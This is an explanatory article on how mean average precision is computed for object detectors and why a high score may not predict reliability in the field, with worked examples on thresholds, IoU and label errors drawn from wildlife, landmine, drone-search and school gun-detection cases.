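# Mean average precision as a measure of how reliable object detectors are in the field

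## What object detectors output, and the step from test score to field reliability

Object detection is the task of finding every object of chosen kinds in an image and marking where each one is. An image classifier, by contrast, puts a single label on the whole image. Ecologists run object detectors on photographs from motion-triggered cameras, emergency agencies use them on drone footage, and school districts use them on security camera video. Modern detectors are neural networks that learn from thousands of images in which people have marked the kind and location of each object.

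Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with mean average precision (mAP), a number between 0 and 1 that they measure on a prepared set of images. Concluding from an mAP of 0.98 that a detector works, and will keep working on a new farm or over a new minefield, takes more steps than it seems to.

### What a detector returns

For each image, a detector outputs a list of detections. Each detection consists of a rectangular box, a class label and, in the usual design that *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) describes, a confidence value for that label, usually between 0 and 1. The developers fix the list of possible classes before training. One photograph from a woodland camera might yield a badger at 0.97, a second badger at 0.41 and, at 0.08, a tree stump mislabelled as a fox.

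A detector is well calibrated if, for example, the detections it scores 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Many detectors are not, so their confidence scores can't be read as probabilities. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), who trained a detector for British wildlife, caution in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* that a detector "can be confidently wrong". mAP uses the scores only to rank detections from most to least confident.

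A working system also needs a chosen cut-off score, called the operating threshold. It ignores every detection that scores below the threshold and acts on the rest. In the photograph above, the system would report one badger with a threshold of 0.5, but two badgers and a fox with a threshold of 0.05.

### Labelled test sets

To test a detector, people draw a box around each object in the test images and name its class. These labelled boxes serve as the answer key.

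The British wildlife detector is a typical, well-documented case. Fergus and colleagues assembled 48,165 labelled objects, mostly from a decade of camera-trap work at sites around the UK. They added images of scarce classes and evened out the numbers, so that no species dominates as grey squirrels or rabbits often do on a real camera. They then split each class into 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing among versions of the model) and 10% for testing, so that even the curlew chick, with only 274 labels, appears in every part. On the validation part, the detector reached an mAP@50 of 0.984. At this threshold, a detection counts as correct if its intersection over union with a labelled box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

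All of these images came from one pool, so the detector was tested on images from the same sites and cameras as its training images. Such test images are called in-distribution, and images from new places, seasons or cameras are called out-of-distribution. Fergus and colleagues say they have not yet measured performance at entirely new sites.

Dividing one pool image by image is common practice. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of waste recognition and found that 20 had split their data this way, while another 9 gave no description of the split. Only one added a test set recorded on a different day. (These programs are classifiers, but people collect and divide images for detectors in much the same way.)

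A random split keeps test images out of the training set, but a test image can still be nearly identical to a training image. An animal that walks past a camera trap typically sets off a burst of nearly identical frames, seconds apart, and the camera photographs the same background for months or years. For that reason, *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), another project on UK wildlife, groups similar images and assigns each whole group to one part of the data. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, measured the overlap by computing a 64-bit fingerprint of every image and grouping images whose fingerprints differed from a central image's in at most 6 bits. Under a random split, 75% of the test images would have had another image from their group in the training set.

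Training and test sets can overlap even when they share no duplicate frames. *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-based Object Detectors* (2025), a study of weed detection, randomly assigned 68% of its images to training, 17% to validation and 15% to testing. Because the cameras had photographed the same plants at several stages of growth, images of one plant taken a few weeks apart could appear in both the training and test sets.

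### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose a few test images contain 10 labelled objects, and the detector returns 9 detections at some threshold. Eight of them match a labelled object, with the right class and enough overlap, and are true positives. One matches nothing and is a false positive. The two labelled objects with no detection are false negatives.

Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, here 8/9, or 0.89. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, here 8/10, or 0.80.

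Both numbers belong to one threshold. Raising it discards the least confident detections, usually the false ones first, but some true ones go with them. Lowering it brings in more of both. For the same ten objects, the results might run like this:

| Operating threshold | Detections | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
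| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Average precision (AP) combines a detector's precision and recall at all confidence thresholds into one number for each class, and mAP is the mean of those numbers over the classes. Someone who deploys the detector has to choose a single threshold, with its own precision and recall.

A detector with a high mAP can still have low precision at the threshold where it is run. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), one such detector found 97% of the apples in orchard photographs at a threshold of 0.05, but it also produced 5,061 false positives, giving it a precision of 0.22.

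A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Fergus and colleagues did this and got a threshold of 0.62, where precision was 0.988 and recall was 0.965. They suggest 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false positives. F1 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which is convenient for comparing models but often wrong when a model is put to use.

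### What field reliability means

The field reliability of an object detector is its recall and false alarm rate at the operating threshold, measured on images from the place of use, and how consistent both are across sites.

The threshold matters because a deployed system uses only one at a time. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that look for missing people in drone images. They chose each detector's threshold once, on clear images, and kept it for every kind of bad weather, reasoning that a search team commits to a threshold before the mission and cannot tune it in mid-flight. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues argue more generally that a deployed detector must be judged at its operating threshold.

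Where a detector is used matters because test images often come from easier conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the two standard image sets for drone search were taken in calm, clear daylight, while real missions take place after floods, storms and nightfall. They add that recall matters in particular because an operator can see and correct a misplaced box, but a frame in which the detector has missed a person looks exactly like a frame with nobody in it.

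Recall is defined the same way in the field as on a test set. False alarms need a different unit, such as alarms per day, per camera or per hectare, because users have to plan for how often the system interrupts somebody. Baltimore County, Maryland, runs a gun detector on 9,500 school cameras, according to the news outlet The Banner, which took the count from a state investigation. One false alarm per camera per month would add up to more than 300 a day.

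The definition includes steadiness because an average over sites can hide a site where the detector fails. A detector with a recall of 0.95 on one farm and 0.55 on the next has the same average as one with 0.75 on both, but it misses 45% of the objects on the second farm instead of 25%. Farms differ in ways that could produce such a gap. *Recent Advances in Vision-Based Beef Cattle Body Measurement Technologies*, a review of camera systems for ranches, mentions lighting, flooring, camera mounting and breed, among others, and recommends treating performance across farms as a key test of practical value.

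### What the errors cost

How much recall is enough, and how many false alarms are too many, depends on the use.

In landmine survey, a false alarm leads to a follow-up inspection, while a miss can leave a mine in ground that people will walk on. Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, according to a monitoring report cited in *SULAND v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026). International standards define clearance as removing or destroying all explosive ordnance in a specified area, to a specified depth or other agreed limits, according to the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. A detector with a recall of 0.95 misses one object in twenty, which falls far short of that standard. *SULAND v2* therefore recommends camera-based detectors for deciding where to look first and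 rejects them as a basis for declaring land safe. It also recommends that users choose the confidence threshold by the risk of the application, not by the best F1 score.

Which detection error is more harmful can depend on the class the designers chose to detect. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a weeding tractor for rice paddies that detects rice and treats anything outside a confident rice detection as a weed. The tractor therefore sprays herbicide on rice plants it fails to detect, which the paper counts as categorically worse than missing a weed. If the designers had trained the detector to find weeds, a false positive would have caused the same damage.

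Gun detection in schools is harder, since a missed gun and a false alarm can both do serious harm. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's software sends possible guns that meet a set threshold to human reviewers, who pass some of them on to the school system. On October 20, 2025, it produced a false positive, flagging a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. The school system's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it within two minutes, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). Eleven minutes later the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert anyway, and police went to the school. Four students have since sued, alleging that officers held them at gunpoint and handcuffed them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

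The state's investigators found that Omnilert's reviewing stage filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system required a call to the police, which works out to fewer than one call for every 2,500 flagged objects. This gives an idea of how much checking is done for each useful alert, but it is not the software's precision, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, as Matthews notes.

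The same product gave no alert before a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, and that the company's chief executive said the gun was not visible to them. If the chief executive is right, a labelled test set built from that footage would record no false negative, because the images would show no gun to draw a box around. Recall measures how many of the visible objects a detector finds, not whether objects are visible to the cameras in the first place, which may matter more for a school.

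### The argument from score to field

The inference from a high mAP to a reliable detector can now be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. The labels against which testers mark the detections are correct.
2. A detector with a high score over all thresholds makes few errors at the one threshold in use.
3. The test set has the same mix of images with and without the objects as the field.
4. The mean over classes is a fair guide to the classes that matter to the user.
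5. The score, or at least the order in which it ranks competing detectors, carries over to new conditions.

If all five hold, a detector with a high mAP will find most of the objects and raise few false alarms in the field. If any fails, the detector may still be reliable, but a high mAP no longer shows that it is.

The last premise includes an alternative because people use mAP for two purposes. A conservation group that wants to know how many animals it will miss needs the score itself to carry over to its own woods. A group choosing between two detectors only needs the better one to stay ahead, even if both scores drop.

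The British wildlife detector illustrates each premise in practice. Its mean average precision of 0.984 depends on the boxes that people drew around some 4,800 validation objects. The score covers every threshold, but the paper gives neither precision nor recall at 0.8, the threshold users are advised to move up to. The held-out test set contains 4,838 labelled objects in 4,820 images, about one per image, whereas a camera in a wood also records empty frames. The mean gives the curlew chick, with 27 validation examples, the same weight as the red fox, with roughly 240. All the images came from the same pool of sites.

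Fergus and colleagues expect mAP@50 to stay comfortably above 0.9 in most UK conditions, based on their field experience and the steady confidence scores on the test images. They say that their paper does not prove this, and that a labelled benchmark across different sites is the most important work still to do.

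## How average precision is computed, from one IoU threshold to ten

Average precision (AP) is computed for one class at one IoU threshold. To get the AP for badgers at an IoU threshold of 0.50, a tester collects the badger detections from all test images, marks each as a true or false positive, and works down the list from most to least confident, noting precision and recall at each step. mAP is an average of AP values, and two papers that both report it may have averaged different sets of them.

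The steps below follow the evaluation code for COCO (Common Objects in Context), the standard benchmark for object detectors. COCO contains more than 330,000 everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote the code in 2015, and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts a copy.

### Matching detections to labels

The code handles one image and one class at a time. It goes through the detections from most to least confident and compares each one with the labelled objects that are still unmatched. If the highest IoU reaches the threshold, the code matches the detection to that object and counts it as a true positive. Otherwise, it counts the detection as a false positive.

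Each label can be matched to only one box, so a second box around the same badger is a false positive, even if it fits the badger perfectly. A box that lands too far from its badger can count as two errors, because the box is a false positive and the badger is a false negative if no other box matches it. As an exception, the code ignores detections that land in a crowd labelled as a single region.

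This procedure does not count true negatives, the places where the detector rightly drew no box. Padilla, Netto and da Silva (2020) explain in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that any image contains an infinite number of boxes that a detector should not draw. Measures that need that count, such as the false positive rate, therefore make no sense here, so testers use precision and recall.

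### From a ranked list to an area

Suppose the test images contain four badgers in total, and the detector returns six badger detections. Three of the detections each match a different badger, and the detector misses the fourth badger.

| Rank | Confidence score | Result | True positives so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | True positive | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | True positive | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
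| 3 | 0.80 | False positive | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | True positive | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | False positive | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.50 | False positive | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Each row gives the precision and recall the detector would have if its operating threshold were set at that score. Recall can only rise or stay level from one row to the next. Precision falls with each false positive and recovers with each true positive, so a plot of precision against recall zigzags. In this example, precision drops to 0.67 at the third detection and climbs back to 0.75 at the fourth.

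Testers smooth out the zigzag before they measure the area under it. In place of the precision at recall r, they take the highest precision at any recall of r or more:

p_interp(r) = max p(r′), over all r′ ≥ r

One way to justify this is that someone who wants to find at least half the badgers is free to pick whichever threshold gives the best precision while still finding half or more. The smoothed curve for the six detections has two steps. Precision is 1.00 for every recall up to 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector never gets that far. The area is:

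AP = 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875

A perfect detector would score 1, so this one has lost 0.3125. Missing the fourth badger accounts for 0.25 of that. The other 0.0625 comes from the false positive at rank 3, which lowered the precision at the third badger. The false positives at ranks 5 and 6 don't affect the score because no true positive comes after them.

### Sampling rules

The exact area is 0.6875, but some benchmarks approximate it. In 2007, PASCAL VOC, an object detection challenge that ran from 2005 to 2012, averaged 11 readings of the smoothed precision, taken at recalls of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For the badgers, six readings are 1.00, two are 0.75 and three are zero, so AP is 7.5/11, or 0.682. COCO's code averages 101 readings, taken at recalls from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For the badgers, 51 are 1.00, 25 are 0.75 and 25 are zero, so AP is 69.75/101, or 0.691.

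These differences are small, but they can reach about two percentage points for the same detector output. Padilla and colleagues work through an example with 15 labelled objects and 24 detections in seven images, at an IoU threshold of 0.30. The exact area is 24.56%, the 11-point rule gives 26.84%, and the score without any smoothing would be about 22.8%. The order of tied detections also matters. Two detections, one true and one false, tie for first place at 95% confidence, and Padilla and colleagues put the true one first. Putting the false one first would lower the exact area to about 22.3%.

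Such choices matter most when a class has few labelled objects. If there are only four labelled badgers, each accounts for a quarter of the recall axis, compared with 0.025% if there are 4,000. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about LVIS, a benchmark with around 1,000 classes. In one set of 5,000 images that LVIS's creators used for analysis, the median class had only nine labelled objects.

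### What the IoU threshold does

IoU runs from 0, for boxes that don't overlap, to 1, for boxes that coincide. Suppose a labelled box is 20 by 20 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 3 pixels too far to the right and 3 pixels too low. The boxes share 17 × 17 = 289 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 289 = 511, so their IoU is 289/511, or 0.57. The same shift with boxes of 200 by 200 pixels gives 38,809/41,191, or 0.94.

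COCO uses ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The same 3-pixel shift passes very different numbers of them depending on the size of the object:

| Size of box (pixels) | IoU after a 3-pixel shift in both directions | Thresholds passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.79 | 6 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.94 | 9 |

A detector could find every object and raise no false positives, but always place its boxes 3 pixels off in this way. At a threshold of 0.50, it would score a perfect 1.00 on objects of any size in the table. Its average over the ten thresholds would be 0.90 if the objects were all 200 pixels wide and 0.20 if they were all 20 pixels wide.

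The strictest thresholds allow very little error in a box's position. At 0.95, a 200-pixel box can be off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically and still pass, while a 20-pixel box fails if it is off by one pixel in either direction. At 0.50, the 200-pixel box can be off by 36 pixels in each direction.

### Averaging over classes and thresholds

mAP@50 is an average over classes only. For mAP@50:95, COCO's code repeats the matching at each of the ten thresholds, so that a detection can be a true positive at 0.50 and a false positive at 0.75, and then averages over thresholds as well. The final score on COCO is the mean of 10 thresholds × 101 recall points × 80 classes, or 80,800 precision readings. If a class has no labelled objects in the test images, the code leaves it out.

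According to *COCO detection evaluation metric*, a copy of the benchmark's own evaluation page, averaging over IoU thresholds was a deliberate break with tradition, meant to reward detectors that place their boxes more accurately. Oksuz and colleagues point out that AP at any one threshold treats a box that barely passes the same as a perfect one. Averaging over ten thresholds therefore rewards accuracy only in steps, and boxes with IoUs of 0.76 and 0.79 still count the same.

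Whether mAP is computed at one IoU threshold or averaged over ten can change which detector scores higher. In COCO results that Padilla and colleagues collected, YOLO v3, a fast detector, beat a version of the slower Faster R-CNN by 57.9 to 55.7 at a threshold of 0.50. (Papers often multiply mAP by 100, so 57.9 means 0.579.) Over all ten thresholds, Faster R-CNN was ahead by 34.9 to 33.0. At 0.50 it had found fewer objects for the same precision, or found them with less precision, but it drew tighter boxes.

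Because small objects are much harder to box, COCO also reports AP separately for three sizes. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, medium ones between that and 96 × 96, and large ones more. To compute AP for small objects, the code ignores larger labels, detections that match them, and unmatched detections that are not small. In the results that Padilla and colleagues list, the detector RetinaNet scored 21.8 on small objects, 42.7 on medium ones, 50.2 on large ones and 39.1 overall. For a user whose objects will mostly be small, as they often are in drone images, the 21.8 is more useful than the overall score.

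### When tight boxes matter

In *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions*, Henrich, Post and colleagues (2025) report AP at a threshold of 0.50 to measure whether a model can roughly detect the pigs, and AP over ten thresholds to measure how precisely it locates them. Precise boxes matter on a pig farm because tracking methods follow each animal by linking boxes from one video frame to the next, often according to how much they overlap, and other software uses the boxes to work out what each animal is doing.

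Tight boxes matter for the rice-paddy tractor too, because it treats whatever lies outside a confident rice detection as a weed. A predicted box that lies wholly inside the labelled one and has an IoU of 0.62 leaves out 38% of the labelled area, but it still counts as fully correct at a threshold of 0.50.

A rough box is usually enough for a drone team looking for a missing person, since the operator can see where the person is. It is also usually enough for ecologists counting badgers, or for a mine survey that only has to decide where to send someone to look first. For these tasks, averaging over the ten IoU thresholds can rank the less useful detector higher. Suppose detector A finds 9 of 10 people, always with an IoU of 0.62, and detector B finds 6 of 10, always with an IoU of 0.92. Neither produces any false positives.

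| Detector | People missed, of 10 | IoU of its boxes | mAP@50 | mAP@50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| B | 4 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Detector B scores twice as high as detector A on mAP@50:95 but misses four times as many people, so a buyer who needs to find people would be wrong to choose B for that score. A buyer who needs tight boxes would wrongly choose A by relying on mAP@50.

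Even mAP@50 can be too strict when objects are small. If a 20-by-20-pixel box around a person is 5 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 0.39. The operator would spot the person at once, but the test would record a false positive and a missed person. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of pitfalls in biomedical imaging, includes this problem. It also lists cases in which the position of an object's centre matters more than its outline. For those, a test could count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of the label, whatever the IoU.

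### Why "mAP" names different numbers

The IoU threshold is the most common source of confusion. COCO's evaluation page makes "no distinction between AP and mAP" and uses AP to mean the average over classes and ten thresholds. Many papers use mAP to mean the value at 0.50 alone. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent detector, lists both values for a range of models on the same 5,000 COCO images. The largest RF-DETR model, for example, scores 78.2 at a threshold of 0.50, 65.4 at 0.75, and 59.9 averaged over all ten thresholds.

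A different test set changes the number even more. Padilla and colleagues list a YOLO v2 detector with 44.0 at a threshold of 0.50 on COCO, and one with 78.2 on PASCAL VOC 2012, where AP is also usually measured at 0.50. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and COCO has 80, and the two detectors were trained on different images. Both numbers are correct, but someone who saw only the 78.2 might expect a much better detector than someone who saw only the 44.0.

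Published descriptions of the matching step also differ. COCO's code gives a label to the most confident detection. In their worked example, Padilla and colleagues instead give it to the box with the highest IoU, so a box with a confidence of 54% is matched ahead of one with 71%. Henrich and colleagues describe pairing all the boxes and labels at once with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall set of pairs, and then sorting by confidence. When a detector draws two boxes around one pig, the choice of rule can change which box counts as the false positive. AP is usually lower if it is the more confident box.

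COCO also limits how many detections count, to 100 per image. Its evaluation page says these are the 100 most confident detections across all classes, but its code keeps the top 100 for each class. The limit makes no difference in most photographs, but in an aerial image with 300 labelled people, a detector restricted to 100 detections cannot exceed a recall of one third. Some benchmarks with crowded images therefore allow 500, and *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on re-examining parts of an image in detail, uses the higher limit where a benchmark specifies it. For CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs, *GRAIN* instead uses the average share of people missed when the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

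Some testers also discard low-scoring detections before they compute AP. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), a paper on spotting drones with event cameras (sensors that record changes in brightness), discards everything below 0.05 and notes that its absolute AP values are specific to that setting. Oksuz and colleagues explain that cutting off the end of the list can reduce the area under the curve but never increase it. A cutoff of 0.75 on the six badger detections would remove the third true positive and lower AP from 0.6875 to 0.50.

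Padilla and colleagues conclude that benchmark results are not comparable unless papers report how they calculated AP, which most of the papers they looked at didn't do. Much of this problem is solved if everyone uses the benchmark's official code with the same settings.

### The case for mAP

One advantage of mAP is that nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. Detectors use the confidence scale differently, so a fixed threshold can make a good detector look useless. If a second detector returned the same six badger detections with every score halved, its scores would run from 0.475 down to 0.25, and it would report no badgers at an operating threshold of 0.5. Its AP would still be 0.6875, because AP depends only on the order of the detections. If the developers of each detector chose their own thresholds, a comparison would partly measure how well they had chosen.

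mAP also makes it hard to score well by giving up on one kind of error. A detector can reach a precision of 1.00 by returning only the detection it is surest of, and a recall near 1.00 by covering the image in boxes. In the badger example, returning only the top detection would give an AP of 0.25. A detector that found all four badgers, but with 99 false positives for every true one throughout its list, would score about 0.01. A high AP requires the detector to find most of the objects and to rank most of them above its mistakes.

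AP combines false detections and missed objects into one score, so it doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. Oksuz and colleagues give an example of two detectors with the same AP, one that finds every object but is wrong in half of its detections, and another that has no false positives but misses half the objects. A mine survey team could work with the first but should refuse the second, while a school worried about false alarms might prefer the second. mAP is therefore more useful to researchers comparing how well two designs rank objects in general than to a buyer with a particular use in mind.

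The strongest argument for mAP is that it lets people compare work they did not do themselves. Henrich and colleagues built their own benchmark for pig detection because many studies report results on image sets that nobody else can get, so there is no way to tell which method is best. COCO goes further by keeping the labels of its test images secret. Researchers upload their detections to a server, which scores every detector with the same code. A difference in mAP between two detectors then comes from how well they did on those images, not from differences in matching rules, sampling or limits on detections.

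### Scores on COCO in late 2026

The best detectors score about 66 on COCO's mAP@50:95. In early November 2026, Codesota's *COCO Benchmark*, an incomplete online list of published results, had Scylla Technologies' ScyllaNet in first place with 66.12, a score from September 2025. Three other models were at 66.0. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper from Meta on a large general-purpose vision model, reports 65.6 on COCO's validation images for a detector built on that model, and 66.1 when the detector also processes altered copies of each image and combines the results. The paper describes performance on COCO as "mostly saturated".

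Codesota's *Microsoft Common Objects in Context* traces the record average precision on that dataset over time, starting with 37.4 for Faster R-CNN in 2015. Padilla and colleagues list four versions of Faster R-CNN at between 34.7 and 36.8, so the early figures are approximate. The record stood at 43.3 in May 2020, 58.9 in July 2021 and 65.5 in March 2024. Between August 2024 and September 2025 it rose by 0.12.

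Most deployed detectors score lower because they have to be fast or run on small computers. Codesota puts real-time detectors at roughly 45 to 55, though RF-DETR's largest version scores 59.9.

An mAP of 66 is an average across IoU thresholds, not the percentage of objects the detector finds. Some of those thresholds are so strict that a box a few pixels off counts as a failure, and the same detector would score well above 66 at a threshold of 0.50. The British wildlife detector's 0.984 is an mAP@50 on images that typically show one labelled animal each, so it doesn't make that detector better than ScyllaNet. COCO's photographs often show many objects, some tiny or half hidden. The nearest comparison is RF-DETR's 78.2 at the same threshold, and most of the gap between 78.2 and 98.4 probably reflects COCO's harder images.

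## How errors in the labels change the score

Using mAP to judge how reliable a detector will be in the field assumes, first, that the labels are correct. Whenever the detector and the annotators disagree, the evaluation code counts an error against the detector. mAP therefore measures agreement with the annotators, which reflects accuracy only as far as they were right and consistent.

### Kinds of label error

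Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image sets, including COCO's 5,000 validation images. Three people in turn marked every object they could see, two drew or checked each box, and at least eleven voted on its class. They found 51,487 objects in the COCO images, compared with 36,781 in the original labels. Judged by the new labels, the old ones had 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed boxes and 254 wrong classes.

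Many of the missing objects are tiny or doubtful. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall with 80% agreement on the class reduces the number of missing boxes to 2,685. An earlier paper by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), estimated that the labels of 1,497 street photographs missed between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the minimum size and certainty required to count a pedestrian. Some boxes are missing by design, because COCO's original annotators marked up to ten objects of a class one by one and painted over the rest as a crowd.

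A missing label can raise or lower the score. In the earlier example, six badger detections had an AP of 0.6875, with a false positive at rank 3. Suppose that detection had found a fifth badger that the annotators overlooked. Adding the missing label would make the first four detections correct, covering four of five badgers, and raise AP to 0.80. If the detector had also missed the fifth badger, adding the label would lower AP to 0.55.

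Loosely drawn labels lower the score of a detector that locates objects accurately. If an annotator leaves a 5-pixel margin on every side of an object 50 pixels square, a detection that fits the object exactly has an IoU of 0.69 with the label and fails six of COCO's ten thresholds.

When an object is labelled with the wrong class, a correct detection counts against the detector twice, as a false positive for the class it predicted and a false negative for the class in the label. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found 410 pairs of almost identical outlines in COCO's validation labels, often around a single object given two classes, such as an armchair labelled as both a chair and a couch.

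Partly hidden objects are hard to label consistently because annotators often have no rule for them. Singh and colleagues found that some of COCO's outlines of televisions include the figurines in front of the screen, while others leave them out.

### Scoring the same detections twice

The clearest evidence of how much labels matter comes from landmine detection. SULAND v2, a dataset that Lekhak and colleagues published in July 2026, has 33,771 video frames from a ground robot. Its 12,433 boxes mark inert or replica mines of two types, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish", both lying on the surface. The training images and the in-distribution test images come from Italy. Another 4,436 images, from the United States, are the out-of-distribution test.

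Another team had released the same images in 2024 with 10,843 boxes. Lekhak and colleagues checked them frame by frame and found mines with no box, boxes that remained after the mine had left the picture, boxes around markers or tags, and half-hidden mines that were labelled in one frame but not in a similar one. They then relabelled every image by hand, and three reviewers voted on each change. In the Italian images, 62% of the old boxes match a new one at an IoU of 0.5, and these matches account for only 51% of the new boxes.

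Lekhak and colleagues trained five sizes of YOLOv8, a fast detector, on the old labels and again on the new ones. They then scored all ten detectors against both sets of test labels. These are the average mAP@50 scores:

| Training labels | Test labels | Italian test images | US images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.4 | 10.1 |
| Old | Old, class codes corrected | not applicable | 35.0 |
| Old | New | 60.4 | 38.4 |
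| New | Old | 43.0 | 10.5 |
| New | Old, class codes corrected | not applicable | 38.2 |
| New | New | 87.5 | 42.9 |

On the Italian images, the same detections from the detectors trained on the new labels scored 87.5 against the new test labels and 43.0 against the old ones. Someone with only the old test labels would have concluded that better training labels made the detectors much worse, since the score fell from 69.4 to 43.0. Against the new test labels, the score rose from 60.4 to 87.5.

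Detectors scored 69.4 even against labels with so many errors, probably because the errors followed patterns, such as boxes with too much background, that detectors trained on those labels learned to reproduce. Part of the 87.5 probably also comes from matching patterns in the labels, because the same team labelled the training and test images. The evidence for the new labels is therefore the frame-by-frame review, not the higher score. Lekhak and colleagues say that some errors probably remain, and they did not measure how often their reviewers agreed.

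The US labels also had a clerical error. Label files store each class as a number, and the Italian files used 0 for the butterfly mine and 1 for the starfish, while the US files reversed them. A detector that found a butterfly mine and named it correctly was marked wrong. For the detectors trained on the old labels, correcting the codes without changing the boxes raised the average score on the US images from 10.1 to 35.0. Replacing the old boxes with the new ones added only 3.4 points more.

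### New labels for COCO

COCO's labels are better than SULAND's were, and correcting them changes scores less. Three groups have done so, with different aims.

Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, had annotators at Sama, a data-labelling company, redraw the labels for all 123,287 COCO training and validation images. They trained the same Faster R-CNN detector on each set of labels and scored both versions on each. On the original COCO labels, the COCO-trained version scored 40.3 mAP@50:95 and the Sama-trained version scored 38.4. On the Sama labels, they scored 39.1 and 40.9 respectively. Each version scored higher on labels from the source it was trained on, and Zimmermann and colleagues regard neither set of labels as better overall.

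Singh and colleagues refined the outlines of COCO's objects with SAM, a model that traces objects in images. They checked every outline in the validation set by eye and added objects that COCO had missed. All fifty detectors they tested scored higher on the new labels, the best of them by 7.7 points. For four strong models, refining the outlines raised the average score from 49.6 to 57.3, and the remaining changes, mostly extra objects, lowered it to 55.5. Nearly all the gain came at strict IoU thresholds. These scores are for outlines (masks), which follow an object's shape more closely than boxes do, so the changes may be larger than they would be for boxes.

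Penquitt and colleagues mainly added objects, many of them small, and most scores on COCO fell. They scored six detectors on the old and new labels for COCO and for KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. The figures are mAP@50:95:

| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
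| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The sharp drop in scores on KITTI has more to do with labelling rules than with labelling mistakes. KITTI's original annotators set aside parts of each image as "don't care" regions, and Penquitt and colleagues labelled the objects in them. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had been trained on the original labels and apparently learned to leave out the same objects. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and had not been trained on KITTI, rose from fourth place to first under the new labels.

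### How closely people agree

Correcting the labels cannot make them perfect, because even careful people draw different boxes around the same object, and the size of the difference depends on the object. *MedSPOT* (2026) had annotators box buttons and other sharp-edged items on the screens of medical software, and measured a mean IoU of 0.874 between them. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children working together, the mean IoU between two annotators was 0.89 for the children's faces but only 0.66 for their left hands and 0.69 for their right. A detector whose boxes had a mean IoU of 0.66 with the labels would typically pass four of COCO's ten thresholds.

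These averages include only objects that both annotators marked. In *Lecture Video Visual Objects (LVVO) Dataset* (2025), two people labelled the same lecture frames, and about one box in six had no match from the other annotator at an IoU of 0.5. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) asked five annotators to outline objects in 186 images from kitchen videos. Where all five outlined an object, their outlines agreed closely, with a mean IoU of 0.90. But for 187 of the 1,422 listed objects, only some annotators drew an outline.

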